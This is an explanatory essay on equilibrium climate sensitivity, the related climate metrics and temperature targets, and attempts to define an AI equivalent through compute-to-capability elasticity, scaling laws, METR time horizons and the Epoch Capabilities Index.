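Many policymakers wanted an agreed value, and a later episode tests whether they needed one. Pearce mentions a Danish prime minister who asked scientists for figures that were certain. In 2013 the IPCC stopped giving a best estimate of ECS. Marcel Crok, who argued for low sensitivity, complained that the IPCC was hiding good news. By contrast, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argued that experts should resist policymakers' demands to make choices look simpler than they are. Two years later, still without an official best estimate, governments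 adopted the Paris Agreement.

ECS probably influenced how people framed the problem more than what they decided. It summarised a complicated system as a rise in global temperature. Lahn thinks this partly explains why governments discussed a temperature limit, and eventually settled on one, when they came to define "dangerous" climate change.

### Social convenience or stubborn physics

If the range lasted because it was convenient, its persistence is weak evidence about the climate, but it may also have lasted because nobody could do better. RealClimate (2006), a blog by climate scientists, conceded that the calculation behind the original range was not very sophisticated, but added that individual later analyses had generally failed to improve on it and that many could not exclude values above 6 °C. Knutti and Hegerl (2008), in *The equilibrium sensitivity of the Earth's temperature to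 radiation changes*, also found high values hard to rule out.

An unchanged range can hide progress. *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'* (Hausfather, 2018) reports the climate scientist Andrew Dessler's view that the Charney panel greatly understated its uncertainty. If the 1979 range should have been much wider, scientists who later defended 1.5 to 4.5 °C with better evidence had learned a great deal. Hannart, Ghil and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Curry's *Uncertain future of climate uncertainty* (2013), describe a related effect, "disconcerting learning", in which scientists discover something new about the climate and become less certain as a result. Both arguments are reasonable, but they imply that an unchanged range alone cannot show whether scientists made rapid progress or none.

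Disputes among the scientists are more informative. Judith Curry, a climate scientist critical of the IPCC's handling of uncertainty, collected several in early 2013, when new studies of the temperature record were giving low estimates of ECS. *Sensitivity about sensitivity* (Curry, 2013) reproduces a comment in which Reto Knutti warned against reading too much into such studies. He said the data constrained ECS only weakly, so the result depended heavily on what researchers assumed beforehand. James Annan, who also estimates ECS, replied that the published literature contradicted this. He thought a value above 4 °C was becoming hard to reconcile with observations, and accused the IPCC's authors of avoiding the new evidence.

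Annan also objected to a survey in which Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues interviewed 14 leading climate scientists. Many of them, he said, had produced the older estimates that were now in doubt, so their agreement added little evidence. He recalled one expert saying openly that he exaggerated the chance of high sensitivity in such surveys to encourage political action, but a recollection about one unnamed colleague is weak evidence about the field. At the IPCC's 2004 workshop, one group asked whether peer pressure affected the values that models produced. It noted that modellers do not adjust their models in advance to reach a chosen sensitivity, though this was the modellers' own account.

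Knutti's point connects the physical and social explanations. When data are weak, the answer depends on prior assumptions, and an established consensus is an obvious source for them. The physics made a wide range unavoidable, but habit helps explain why that range was so often exactly 1.5 to 4.5 °C and not, say, 1.8 to 5 °C. The habit was probably not very strong, since the IPCC narrowed the range in 2021 when better evidence allowed it. In doing so, the IPCC relied partly on the 2020 assessment by Sherwood and colleagues, which Annan and Knutti had both co-authored.

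### Five tests for a headline parameter

The history of ECS suggests what made it usable as a headline parameter, and each reason can serve as a test for other candidates. These reasons come from this one case and are not an established standard.

*Common definition.* Modelling groups could compare results because they had all doubled carbon dioxide in their models and measured the same thing. The definition was never perfectly uniform, and RealClimate points out that scientists have to convert between versions. A candidate AI risk parameter passes if people who give different values are estimating the same quantity, or can convert between their definitions.

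Scientists can estimate ECS from several independent lines of evidence: physical processes, recent temperatures and past climates. If every estimate had come from similar models, agreement might have reflected only the models' shared mistakes.

A headline parameter should stay roughly constant over the range in which people use it. People use ECS to calculate the warming from many different concentrations of carbon dioxide, which works only if each doubling causes about the same warming. The feedback parameter does vary, so ECS meets this condition only approximately. A number that changed greatly every few years would be of little use for forecasting, even if it described the past.

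Knutti and Hegerl describe equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) as helping to translate carbon dioxide levels, which governments can influence, into warming, which they care about. A number without that link may interest scientists but be of no use to policymakers.

Equilibrium climate sensitivity was useful to modellers, economists and negotiators, who understood it in different ways. It also helps people interpret models that disagree. When the newest climate models gave values from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, the Met Office's *Global warming unlikely to be small* recommended the 2020 assessment of sensitivity as context for the models' projections. The Met Office had a direct interest in this, since its own latest models were near the top of that range.

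The philosopher Boaz Miller has proposed conditions for deciding when agreement among experts is a sign of knowledge. As Hulme summarises them, the experts should share standards of evidence, different lines of evidence should seem to converge, and the experts should come from diverse social backgrounds. The first two conditions resemble the tests of common definition and independent evidence. The third has no equivalent among the five tests, which cover whether varied groups can use a number but not whether varied people produced it.

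The list is weak because it comes from a single success, and other numbers may have had the same qualities and failed. It also includes no test for resistance to manipulation. No government or company can change the planet's climate sensitivity to make itself look better, so the history of ECS is no guide to a number that the people being measured can change.

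## What climate sensitivity left out, and the numbers policy used instead

Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) measures only the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide. Governments make decisions about particular decades, places and costs, and ECS alone is little help with any of them.

ECS is a global average, and most people live in places that warm by more or less than that. Allan, Arias and colleagues, in *Summary for Policymakers*, the short version of the IPCC's 2021 report, put warming from the late nineteenth century to 2011–2020 at 1.09 °C globally, 1.59 °C over land and 0.88 °C over the ocean. Hot days have warmed even more. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, calculated that the hottest day of the year, averaged over the world's land, was 1.92 °C warmer in 2016–2025 than before industrialisation.

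Damage depends on much besides temperature. If people removed enough carbon dioxide from the air to cool the planet, sea level would still take centuries to millennia to reverse course, according to Allan and colleagues. Other damage could come abruptly, after a "tipping point" such as the collapse of an ocean current. Van der Sluijs and colleagues complained in 2010 that the IPCC gave tipping points too little prominence because scientists could not agree on how severe they would be. They argued that planners should consider such extremes even when nobody can say how likely they are.

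ECS also leaves out what people will do. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7 °C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 1.9 °C if governments carry out everything they have announced. The 0.8 °C difference comes entirely from emissions.

### How fast the warming comes

Scientists use the *transient climate response* (TCR) to describe the pace of warming. Modellers raise carbon dioxide by 1 per cent a year, so that it doubles after about 70 years, and record how much the surface has warmed by then. The oceans are still taking up heat at that point, so the TCR is lower than ECS. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 1.8 °C, with a likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 °C.

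The energy budget shows how the two are related. While the planet is warming steadily, the oceans take up heat roughly in proportion to the warming so far, so the net energy flow N is about κΔT, where κ measures how readily the oceans absorb heat. Putting this into N = F − λΔT gives

TCR ≈ F₂ₓ ÷ (λ + κ)

With a forcing of 3.93 W/m², an ECS of 3 °C and a TCR of 1.8 °C, κ comes to about 0.87. Keeping κ at that value and changing only ECS gives these results:

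| ECS | Feedback parameter λ | TCR |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 1.97 | 1.4 °C |
| 3 °C | 1.31 | 1.8 °C |
| 5 °C | 0.79 | 2.4 °C |
| 8 °C | 0.49 | 2.9 °C |

ECS quadruples from the top row to the bottom, but TCR only doubles. In a very sensitive climate, most of the additional warming comes after the first 70 years. The warming in the long upper tail of ECS would therefore mainly affect later generations, though people alive now may cause it.

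### Warming per tonne

The TCR still starts from a concentration of carbon dioxide, but governments control emissions. To convert emissions into a concentration, they need to know how much of each year's emissions stays in the air. Allan and colleagues report that land and ocean have absorbed about 56 per cent of emissions over the past six decades.

A single number can cover both steps, from emissions to concentration and from concentration to temperature, because warming is almost proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. As the concentration rises, each additional tonne traps slightly less heat than the one before, but more of it stays in the air, and the two effects roughly cancel. Scientists call this number the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE). The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a likely range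 of 0.27 to 0.63 °C.

The TCRE can be turned round to give a *carbon budget*, the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming reaches a chosen limit. Forster and colleagues worked one out for 1.5 °C in their 2026 update:

1. Human activity had already caused 1.24 °C of warming, on average, over 2016 to 2025. They expected another 0.10 °C from changes in other gases and in aerosols, which left 0.16 °C for carbon dioxide.
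2. Dividing 0.16 by 0.45 gives about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of that decade.
3. People had emitted 213 billion tonnes between the middle of the decade and the end of 2025. Thawing permafrost and similar feedbacks take up another 7 billion.

This leaves about 140 billion tonnes. Their published figure is 130 billion, probably because they rounded the inputs when describing the sum. At the 2025 rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, that amount would last a little more than three years.

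A budget suits policy better than ECS does because governments can count, tax or forbid a tonne of carbon dioxide. Emitting that tonne this year rather than in ten years makes little difference to the peak temperature, so governments can compare very different plans by adding up their emissions. Because warming is proportional to cumulative emissions, it continues as long as net carbon dioxide emissions stay above zero. Any temperature limit therefore requires net zero emissions, whatever the value of the TCRE.

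Governments did not gain precision by switching. The top of the likely range for the TCRE is 2.3 times the bottom, against 1.6 times for ECS, partly because the TCRE includes uncertainty about how much carbon the land and oceans will absorb. The 1.5 °C budget is especially uncertain now because it is a small difference between large quantities. Revising past warming by 0.01 °C changes it by 22 billion tonnes, about half a year of emissions. Forster and colleagues note that success or failure in cutting other pollutants could change it by around 200 billion tonnes either way, more than the entire budget. The budget also depends on how much risk people accept. An even chance of staying under 1.5 °C allows 130 billion tonnes. For an 83 per cent chance, Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives 30 billion tonnes, which it expected the world to use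 up during 2026. In November 2026 the Global Carbon Project, an international research group, gave another figure, 150 billion tonnes, in Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*. All these figures indicate that very little is left, but none is precise enough to divide among countries to the last billion tonnes.

### Whether the upper bound of ECS matters

In October 2007 two Oxford climate scientists, Myles Allen and David Frame, published "Call off the quest", a short article in *Science* arguing that researchers should worry less about finding an upper limit for ECS. The journal printed it alongside Roe and Baker's paper on why the distribution has a long tail.

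Their first argument was that the limit might be impossible to find. A world that warmed by 4 °C or more would differ so much from today's that nobody could predict when the warming would stop, and any upper limit would rest on untestable assumptions. RealClimate added Roe and Baker's related point that some of the uncertainty may exist because the feedbacks vary, and that research could not remove that part.

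Allen and Frame's second argument was that the limit hardly matters. According to *Exactly how sensitive is our climate?* (2007), an Oxford University press release, Frame said that people could only discover whether ECS was as high as 5 °C by stubbornly holding greenhouse gases constant for centuries. He expected them to revise their targets as they saw how the climate responded. The greater danger was choosing a target concentration too early and sticking to it. The economist Gary Yohe agreed that policies should adjust to new information, but he thought the process would be hard to design, because a policy that can change for good reasons can also change on a political whim.

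Carbon dioxide is set to reach 427.7 parts per million in 2026. If it stayed there permanently, carbon dioxide alone would eventually cause 1.8 °C of warming with an ECS of 3 °C, or 3.1 °C with an ECS of 5 °C. A government that meant to hold the concentration constant would badly need to know which value was right, but one that meant to cut emissions to zero and keep adjusting would need that knowledge much less, because the concentration would start to fall.

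There is still a good case for narrowing the range. People who build ports and sea defences, or decide where a city should grow, cannot revise their choices every decade. Learning the climate's sensitivity by observing warming is also slow, since much of the additional warming in a sensitive climate comes late. Adaptive policy also requires governments to respond, and Climate Action Tracker finds that overall progress on emissions has essentially stalled for five years. Allen himself set this condition when he said that later generations would need the good sense to adapt.

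Allen and Frame were right that governments should cut emissions first under any plausible upper bound on climate sensitivity. But they were too pessimistic about research, since by 2020 Sherwood and colleagues had made values above 4.5 °C look much less likely.

### What the tail costs

Economists had a different reason to care about high values. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that warming will cost 2 per cent of world income and a 5 per cent chance that it will cost 50 per cent (these figures are invented). The expected cost is 1.9 + 2.5 = 4.4 per cent, and more than half of it comes from the unlikely outcome. Someone who planned for the median would prepare for only 2 per cent. The Stern Review, a 2006 study of climate economics for the British government, argued that uncertainty is a reason for stricter long-term policy (quoted in Global Dashboard, 2007).

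The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman went further in 2009, arguing in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that the expected cost might have no finite value. Economists usually assume that losing a given amount of money hurts more the poorer people are. In one common version, welfare equals −1/c, where c is consumption, so each halving of consumption does twice as much harm as the last. Halving it from 1 to ½ lowers welfare by 1, the next halving lowers it by 2, and the one after that by 4. If each halving is also less than half as likely as the one before, the contributions to the expected loss shrink and the total is finite. If the probabilities fall more slowly than that, the contributions grow and the total has no limit.

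Weitzman thought climate change could be a case of the second kind. Scientists have little data about extreme warming, so the probability they give it should decline slowly as the warming gets larger. For illustration, he assumed a 1 per cent chance that ECS exceeds 10 °C. An economist can always get a finite answer by assuming a worst possible loss, but the answer then depends heavily on that assumption, about which there is almost no evidence. Weitzman's practical conclusion was that standard cost-benefit studies, which concentrated on moderate warming, looked far more exact than they were, not that society should spend everything it has on cutting emissions.

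William Nordhaus of Yale, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He accepted the mathematics but thought that its conditions rarely held. The result holds only if the tail declines slowly and the loss of welfare grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would pay almost anything to remove a tiny risk of extinction, from asteroids for example, and real societies don't behave like that. Nordhaus also pointed out that people can learn and change course. In his own modelling, a catastrophe required high sensitivity, severe damage and a failure of policy together.

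Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree largely about whether people would find out in time, as Allen and Frame assumed they would. Nordhaus is more convincing about infinite costs, since no one acts as if any loss were infinitely bad. But Weitzman is still right to make the weaker claim that a cost estimate based on the middle of the distribution can miss most of the expected damage. For the same reason, narrowing the range for ECS is more valuable than Allen and Frame thought. The IPCC's 2021 range leaves about a 5 per cent chance of ECS above 5 °C, a much thinner tail than Weitzman assumed.

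### Numbers that misled or lost authority

Climate scientists had long made projections by averaging the results of all the major models, weighting each equally. In the latest generation, the most sensitive models pulled this average up and made it unreliable. In 2021 the IPCC therefore stopped relying on the plain average for global temperature. It combined the models' projections with evidence of how well each had reproduced past warming and with its own separate estimate of climate sensitivity, which reduced the influence of the most sensitive models.

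The IPCC had no comparable method for rainfall and many other variables, so it often described them by level of warming rather than by date. A model that reaches 2 °C too early may still give a reasonable picture of rainfall in a world that is 2 °C warmer. But in 2022 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues warned in *Nature* that other researchers were still averaging all the models and so overstating future warming.

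Global warming potentials caused a different problem. In the late 1980s, Lahn writes, the United States and some other countries wanted a climate agreement to cover all greenhouse gases, and negotiators needed a common unit. A gas's warming potential is the heating caused by a tonne of it over a set period, divided by the heating from a tonne of carbon dioxide over the same period. Someone has to choose that period, and the choice affects the result because gases last for different lengths of time. Methane traps a lot of heat but mostly disappears within a couple of decades, while much of the carbon dioxide remains for centuries. According to the IPCC's 2021 report, a tonne of methane counts as about 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years and about 28 over 100.

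The choice of period depends on how much people care about the near future compared with the distant one, so physics cannot settle it. The IPCC's first report offered three periods for discussion. Policymakers soon treated the numbers as facts and used them to set national commitments and price carbon credits.

The choice of time horizon greatly affects methane's share of total emissions. Forster and colleagues, who use the 100-year values, put the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 at the equivalent of 56.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, of which methane made up 9.3 billion, or 16 per cent. With the 20-year weight, methane would come to about 27 billion tonnes, or 36 per cent of a total of 74 billion if the other gases kept their weights. A country with many cattle would report much higher emissions even if it released the same amount of each gas. Allan and colleagues point out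 that the choice also affects the year in which a country can claim to have reached net zero for all greenhouse gases.

The IPCC's 2007 box of emission cuts, known as the "Bali Box", lost its authority for a political reason. For a path roughly consistent with 2 °C, it gave developed countries a cut of 25 to 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020. It gave no figure for developing countries, only a "substantial deviation from baseline" in several regions. Negotiators could agree on the box partly because its entry for developing countries was so vague. Later figures for those countries, cuts of 15 to 30 per cent below what they would otherwise emit, set off a dispute over fairness. Lahn describes the dispute as a disagreement about the values and assumptions beneath the finding, which better measurements could not have resolved.

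### The 2 °C and 1.5 °C limits

A limit on warming became the dominant number in climate policy. The 1992 UN climate treaty did not define "dangerous" interference with the climate. The European Union adopted 2 °C as its threshold in 1996 and promoted it until the treaty's members formally accepted it in 2010. Developing countries and campaigners considered 2 °C unsafe, but Lahn notes that they asked for a lower limit rather than objecting to having one. The Paris Agreement of 2015 added 1.5 °C as a more ambitious goal.

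Scientists usually call the 2 °C limit a political choice, and the IPCC has never endorsed any temperature as the point where danger begins. The European Union nevertheless believed that it had taken the figure from the science, and newspapers often described it as a scientific limit. Evidence informed the choice, since IPCC reports increasingly organised the effects of climate change by degrees of warming. But it pointed to risks that grow with temperature, so someone had to decide how much risk was too much.

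Once governments had chosen a limit, scientists could calculate carbon budgets from it, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began to report each year on the gap between what countries promise and what the limit requires. According to the October 2026 edition, described in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), even the lowest remaining path to 1.5 °C needs emissions to fall by 18 per cent by 2030. Current pledges would cut them by 5 to 8 per cent if countries kept them all. UNEP needs an agreed limit to measure this gap, but publishing the measurement has not led countries to close it.

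Critics complain that the limits made people imagine a cliff edge. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, says that the 1.5 °C target helped to focus attention and hold governments to account. But many people came to believe that everything would be lost beyond it, while the science pointed to many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5 °C, campaigners had to explain quickly that they had not lost. The essay finds a similar habit in arguments about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, as if AI would turn from safe to dangerous overnight.

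Part of the confusion in 2024 was about the definition of the limit, which refers to an average over decades, so one hot year does not breach it. Forster and colleagues put human-caused warming at 1.37 °C in 2025 and expect it to reach 1.5 °C around 2030. UNEP now considers a lasting breach unavoidable, and public reactions to its 2026 report support the complaint about cliff edges. The UN's information centre for western Europe headed its page on the report, UNRIC's *Climate* (2026), with the statement that the 1.5 °C goal was "no longer viable". UNEP itself, in a text reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), wrote that countries could still keep the Paris goals within reach and that exceeding 1.5 °C "does not mark a single uniform state of risk", because every further fraction of a degree and every further year does more harm.

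UNEP has kept 1.5 °C as a level to return to. On its lowest path, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C around mid-century and has about an even chance of falling back to 1.5 °C or below by 2100. Climate Action Tracker wants a stricter end-of-century target, ideally 1.2 to 1.3 °C. Governments that once had a single temperature to stay under now have to agree on how high the peak may be, how long it may last and what the final temperature should be.

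## How much capability a given increase in compute buys

The closest AI equivalent of equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is the *compute-to-capability elasticity*, the percentage change in a capability measure for a one per cent change in compute. If Y is the measure, C is compute and ε is the elasticity, then

Y ∝ C^ε

With an elasticity of 0.5, one per cent more compute raises the capability measure by about half a per cent, and ten times as much compute raises it by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. The elasticity links compute to what AI systems can do, much as ECS links carbon dioxide to warming. Companies buy compute and governments can restrict it, so someone who knew the elasticity could estimate how far a cap on compute would hold AI back.

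Climate scientists measure warming in degrees, and a degree is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but AI capability has no such unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can tell whether AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall without an interval scale, on which one extra point always stands for the same amount of improvement. In his view, every existing scale measures something that is only related to capability. This is a serious problem for an elasticity, because if one researcher reports a measure Y and another reports Y², they will rank all models identically, but the second will find twice the elasticity.

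### Scaling laws

Researchers first found a regular relationship with compute for pretraining loss. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the pretraining loss.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model.
- D is the number of tokens, the pieces of text used in training.
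- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A, B, α and β are constants. The exponents α and β determine how quickly a larger model and more text reduce the loss.

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so C ≈ 6ND, and making the model 1 per cent larger means using about 1 per cent less text. The larger model lowers the term A/N^α by α per cent, while the missing text raises B/D^β by β per cent. The split is best when the two changes cancel:

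α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

If the developer keeps this balance as compute grows, the two terms stay in a fixed ratio and shrink at the same rate. That requires N to grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D to grow as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting either into its own term gives

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

L − E is the *reducible loss*, the part that more compute can remove. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, which give a combined exponent of 0.154, so ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30 per cent. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, a group that collects data on AI, re-estimated the exponents at about 0.35 and 0.37, which raises the combined exponent to 0.18 and the cut to about 34 per cent. This small difference compounds, so halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute on the first estimate and about 47 times on the second.

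Both results are now history, since they describe one family of models from 2022 and one collection of text.

The size of the improvement from extra compute depends on whether it is measured in reducible loss or total loss. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) gives 1.69 as the 2022 value of E, the irreducible loss, and calculates a reducible loss of 0.14 for a model trained with as much compute as GPT-4. Ten times the compute would lower the reducible loss to about 0.10, a fall of 30 per cent, but the total loss would fall only from 1.83 to 1.79, or about 2 per cent.

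Liu also converts loss into the amount of text an ideal judge would have to read to reach ten-to-one odds about whether a person or a machine wrote it. The judge needs about ln 10 ÷ (L − E) tokens, which is 17 for the model above and 24 after a tenfold increase in compute. Liu estimates that human judges need 5 to 14 times as much text. Applying this method to whole scientific papers, Liu calculated that a GPT scaled up enough to write human-like papers would cost about 200 years of global economic output, and concluded that the first artificial general intelligence would almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT. Developers have in fact improved their models by several methods that the scaling law leaves out.

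### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure and found that the time an expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

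METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score.
2. It pays professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates.
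3. The model attempts each task six times, with limits on time and on the amount of text it may produce. Reviewers check for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through one half.

The curve has the form

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success declines. If b were 1, the model would succeed one time in three at tasks twice as long as its horizon, and its 80 per cent horizon would be a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon.

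A model with a two-hour horizon can still fail at some work that takes a person two hours. The people METR timed were new to the task, like freelancers on their first day. Real jobs are also messier than tasks that a computer can score, and METR found that models do worse on messier tasks. The model's 50% success rate at two hours is an average across tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

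From 2019 to 2025 the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, but growth has been faster since 2024. METR (2026) put the doubling time for that more recent period at 109 days with its first set of tasks and 89 days with an enlarged set. These rates amount to tenfold and seventeenfold growth a year. The enlarged set lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent.

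*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent. But systematic errors as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The elasticity of the time horizon would therefore change as the horizon grew, even if compute had a perfectly steady effect on ability.

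The scale has also become less precise at the top. In early 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval is wide because the model could do almost everything in the test, METR had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of those were guesses. In January she had predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

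METR responded with harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A single time horizon therefore cannot describe what a model can do, because the same model may complete days of programming work and still be unable to design a useful test.

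### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model a capability S and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope a, and assume that

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(S − d)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise from near zero to near 100 per cent as models improve.

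The method can compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. In an invented example, model A scores 90 per cent on an easy benchmark and model B scores 40 per cent on a hard one. A third model scores 70 per cent on the easy benchmark and 10 per cent on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the formula puts A 1.35 units above the third model and B 1.79 units above it, so B is more capable than A by 0.44 units. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, choosing the values that best fitted 1,324 scores.

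The scores fix only the models' relative positions, so someone has to choose a zero and a unit. The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Ho and colleagues found that capability tracks the logarithm of the time horizon fairly closely, with an R² of 0.85. On their fitted line, each extra point corresponds to a time horizon about 17 per cent longer. Between the two anchor models, however, the measured horizon rose from 19 to 137 minutes, which is only about 10 per cent per point, compounded.

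Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 is ahead of GPT-6 Astra, 167 to 164. Ho and colleagues expected such cases and accept that one number cannot fully describe capability. They cite an analysis in which a second component, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, explained much of the remaining variation.

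A high score on the index also doesn't guarantee good work. Epoch AI gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Researchers can isolate the effect of compute by comparing models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this for two open model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They estimated that 1 per cent more training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45 per cent. The relationship was roughly linear on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. They inferred many of the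 horizons from benchmark scores, so the estimate is based on limited data.

Ho and colleagues used three generations of Llama models. Their equation is

S = k × ln C + b

where k is the capability gained from compute and b is the quality of the training methods. It has the same form as the formula for warming from carbon dioxide. Their average k of 0.168 is worth about 2.8 index points per doubling of compute, or 9 points for a tenfold increase. The three generations gave values from 0.12 to 0.20. Their conversion to time horizons turns the average into an elasticity of 0.62, and the value for Llama 3.1 into 0.44. That nearly matches Whitfill and colleagues' figure, but both teams used Llama 3.1, so the agreement is weak evidence.

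*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses Epoch's work to derive a much larger elasticity, 6.5, because it defines capability as e raised to the power of the index. If the base were 2 instead of e, the elasticity would be 4.5.

| Measure of capability | Estimate | Elasticity | Effect of tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss | Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | −0.154 | 30 per cent lower |
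| Reducible loss | Re-estimate, 2024 | −0.18 | 34 per cent lower |
| Time horizon | Whitfill and colleagues | 0.45 | 2.8 times as long |
| Time horizon, converted from the index | Ho and colleagues | 0.62 | 4.2 times as long |
| e to the power of the index | *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | 6.5 | 3 million times as high |

Most of the spread comes from the choice of measure. In index points, the last row is a gain of about 15 and Ho and colleagues calculate 9, so the two estimates differ by less than a factor of two. The measurements are also too imprecise to settle such differences using individual models. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon spans a factor of 12, more than four times the effect that Whitfill and colleagues expect from ten times the compute.

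### Why the elasticity drifts

Developers also find ways to get more from the same compute. Figures collected by Epoch AI, many of them rough estimates, show how much this matters.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Time horizon in minutes (error range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0.15 (0.07–0.25) |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.4 (2.5–9.7) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 110 (48–232) |
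| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 42 (19–82) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 137 (67–271) |

Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, compute grew 68-fold and the time horizon grew 36-fold, which would make the elasticity 0.85. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, compute tripled and the horizon grew 26-fold, for an apparent elasticity of 2.8. The small model gpt-oss-120b had a quarter of GPT-4's compute and eight times its horizon, so an elasticity calculated from that pair would be negative, implying that more compute makes models worse.

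These comparisons mix compute with *algorithmic efficiency*, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Whitfill and colleagues separate the two by treating better algorithms as if they were extra compute:

growth of time horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Suppose compute grows fourfold a year, close to the historical rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, so effective compute grows 14-fold. With an elasticity of 0.45, the time horizon grows by 14 to the power of 0.45, or 3.3-fold a year, which means it doubles about every seven months. This matches METR's long-run trend, but the match doesn't test the model, because Whitfill and colleagues derived the 3.5 from that trend. A forecaster who attributed all the growth to compute would divide the yearly change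 in the logarithm of the time horizon by that of compute alone and get an elasticity of 0.86, nearly twice the correct value.

Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress precisely. The 95 per cent interval for the 3.5-fold estimate runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year. Ho and colleagues give a central estimate of 6-fold a year, with a range from 1-fold to 50-fold, mainly because they are unsure of k.

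Better algorithms do not change the elasticity if they help equally at every scale. In Ho and colleagues' equation, they would only raise b. But some methods may help large models more than small ones, which would change k. Ho and colleagues assume that this does not happen and say they lack the data to check.

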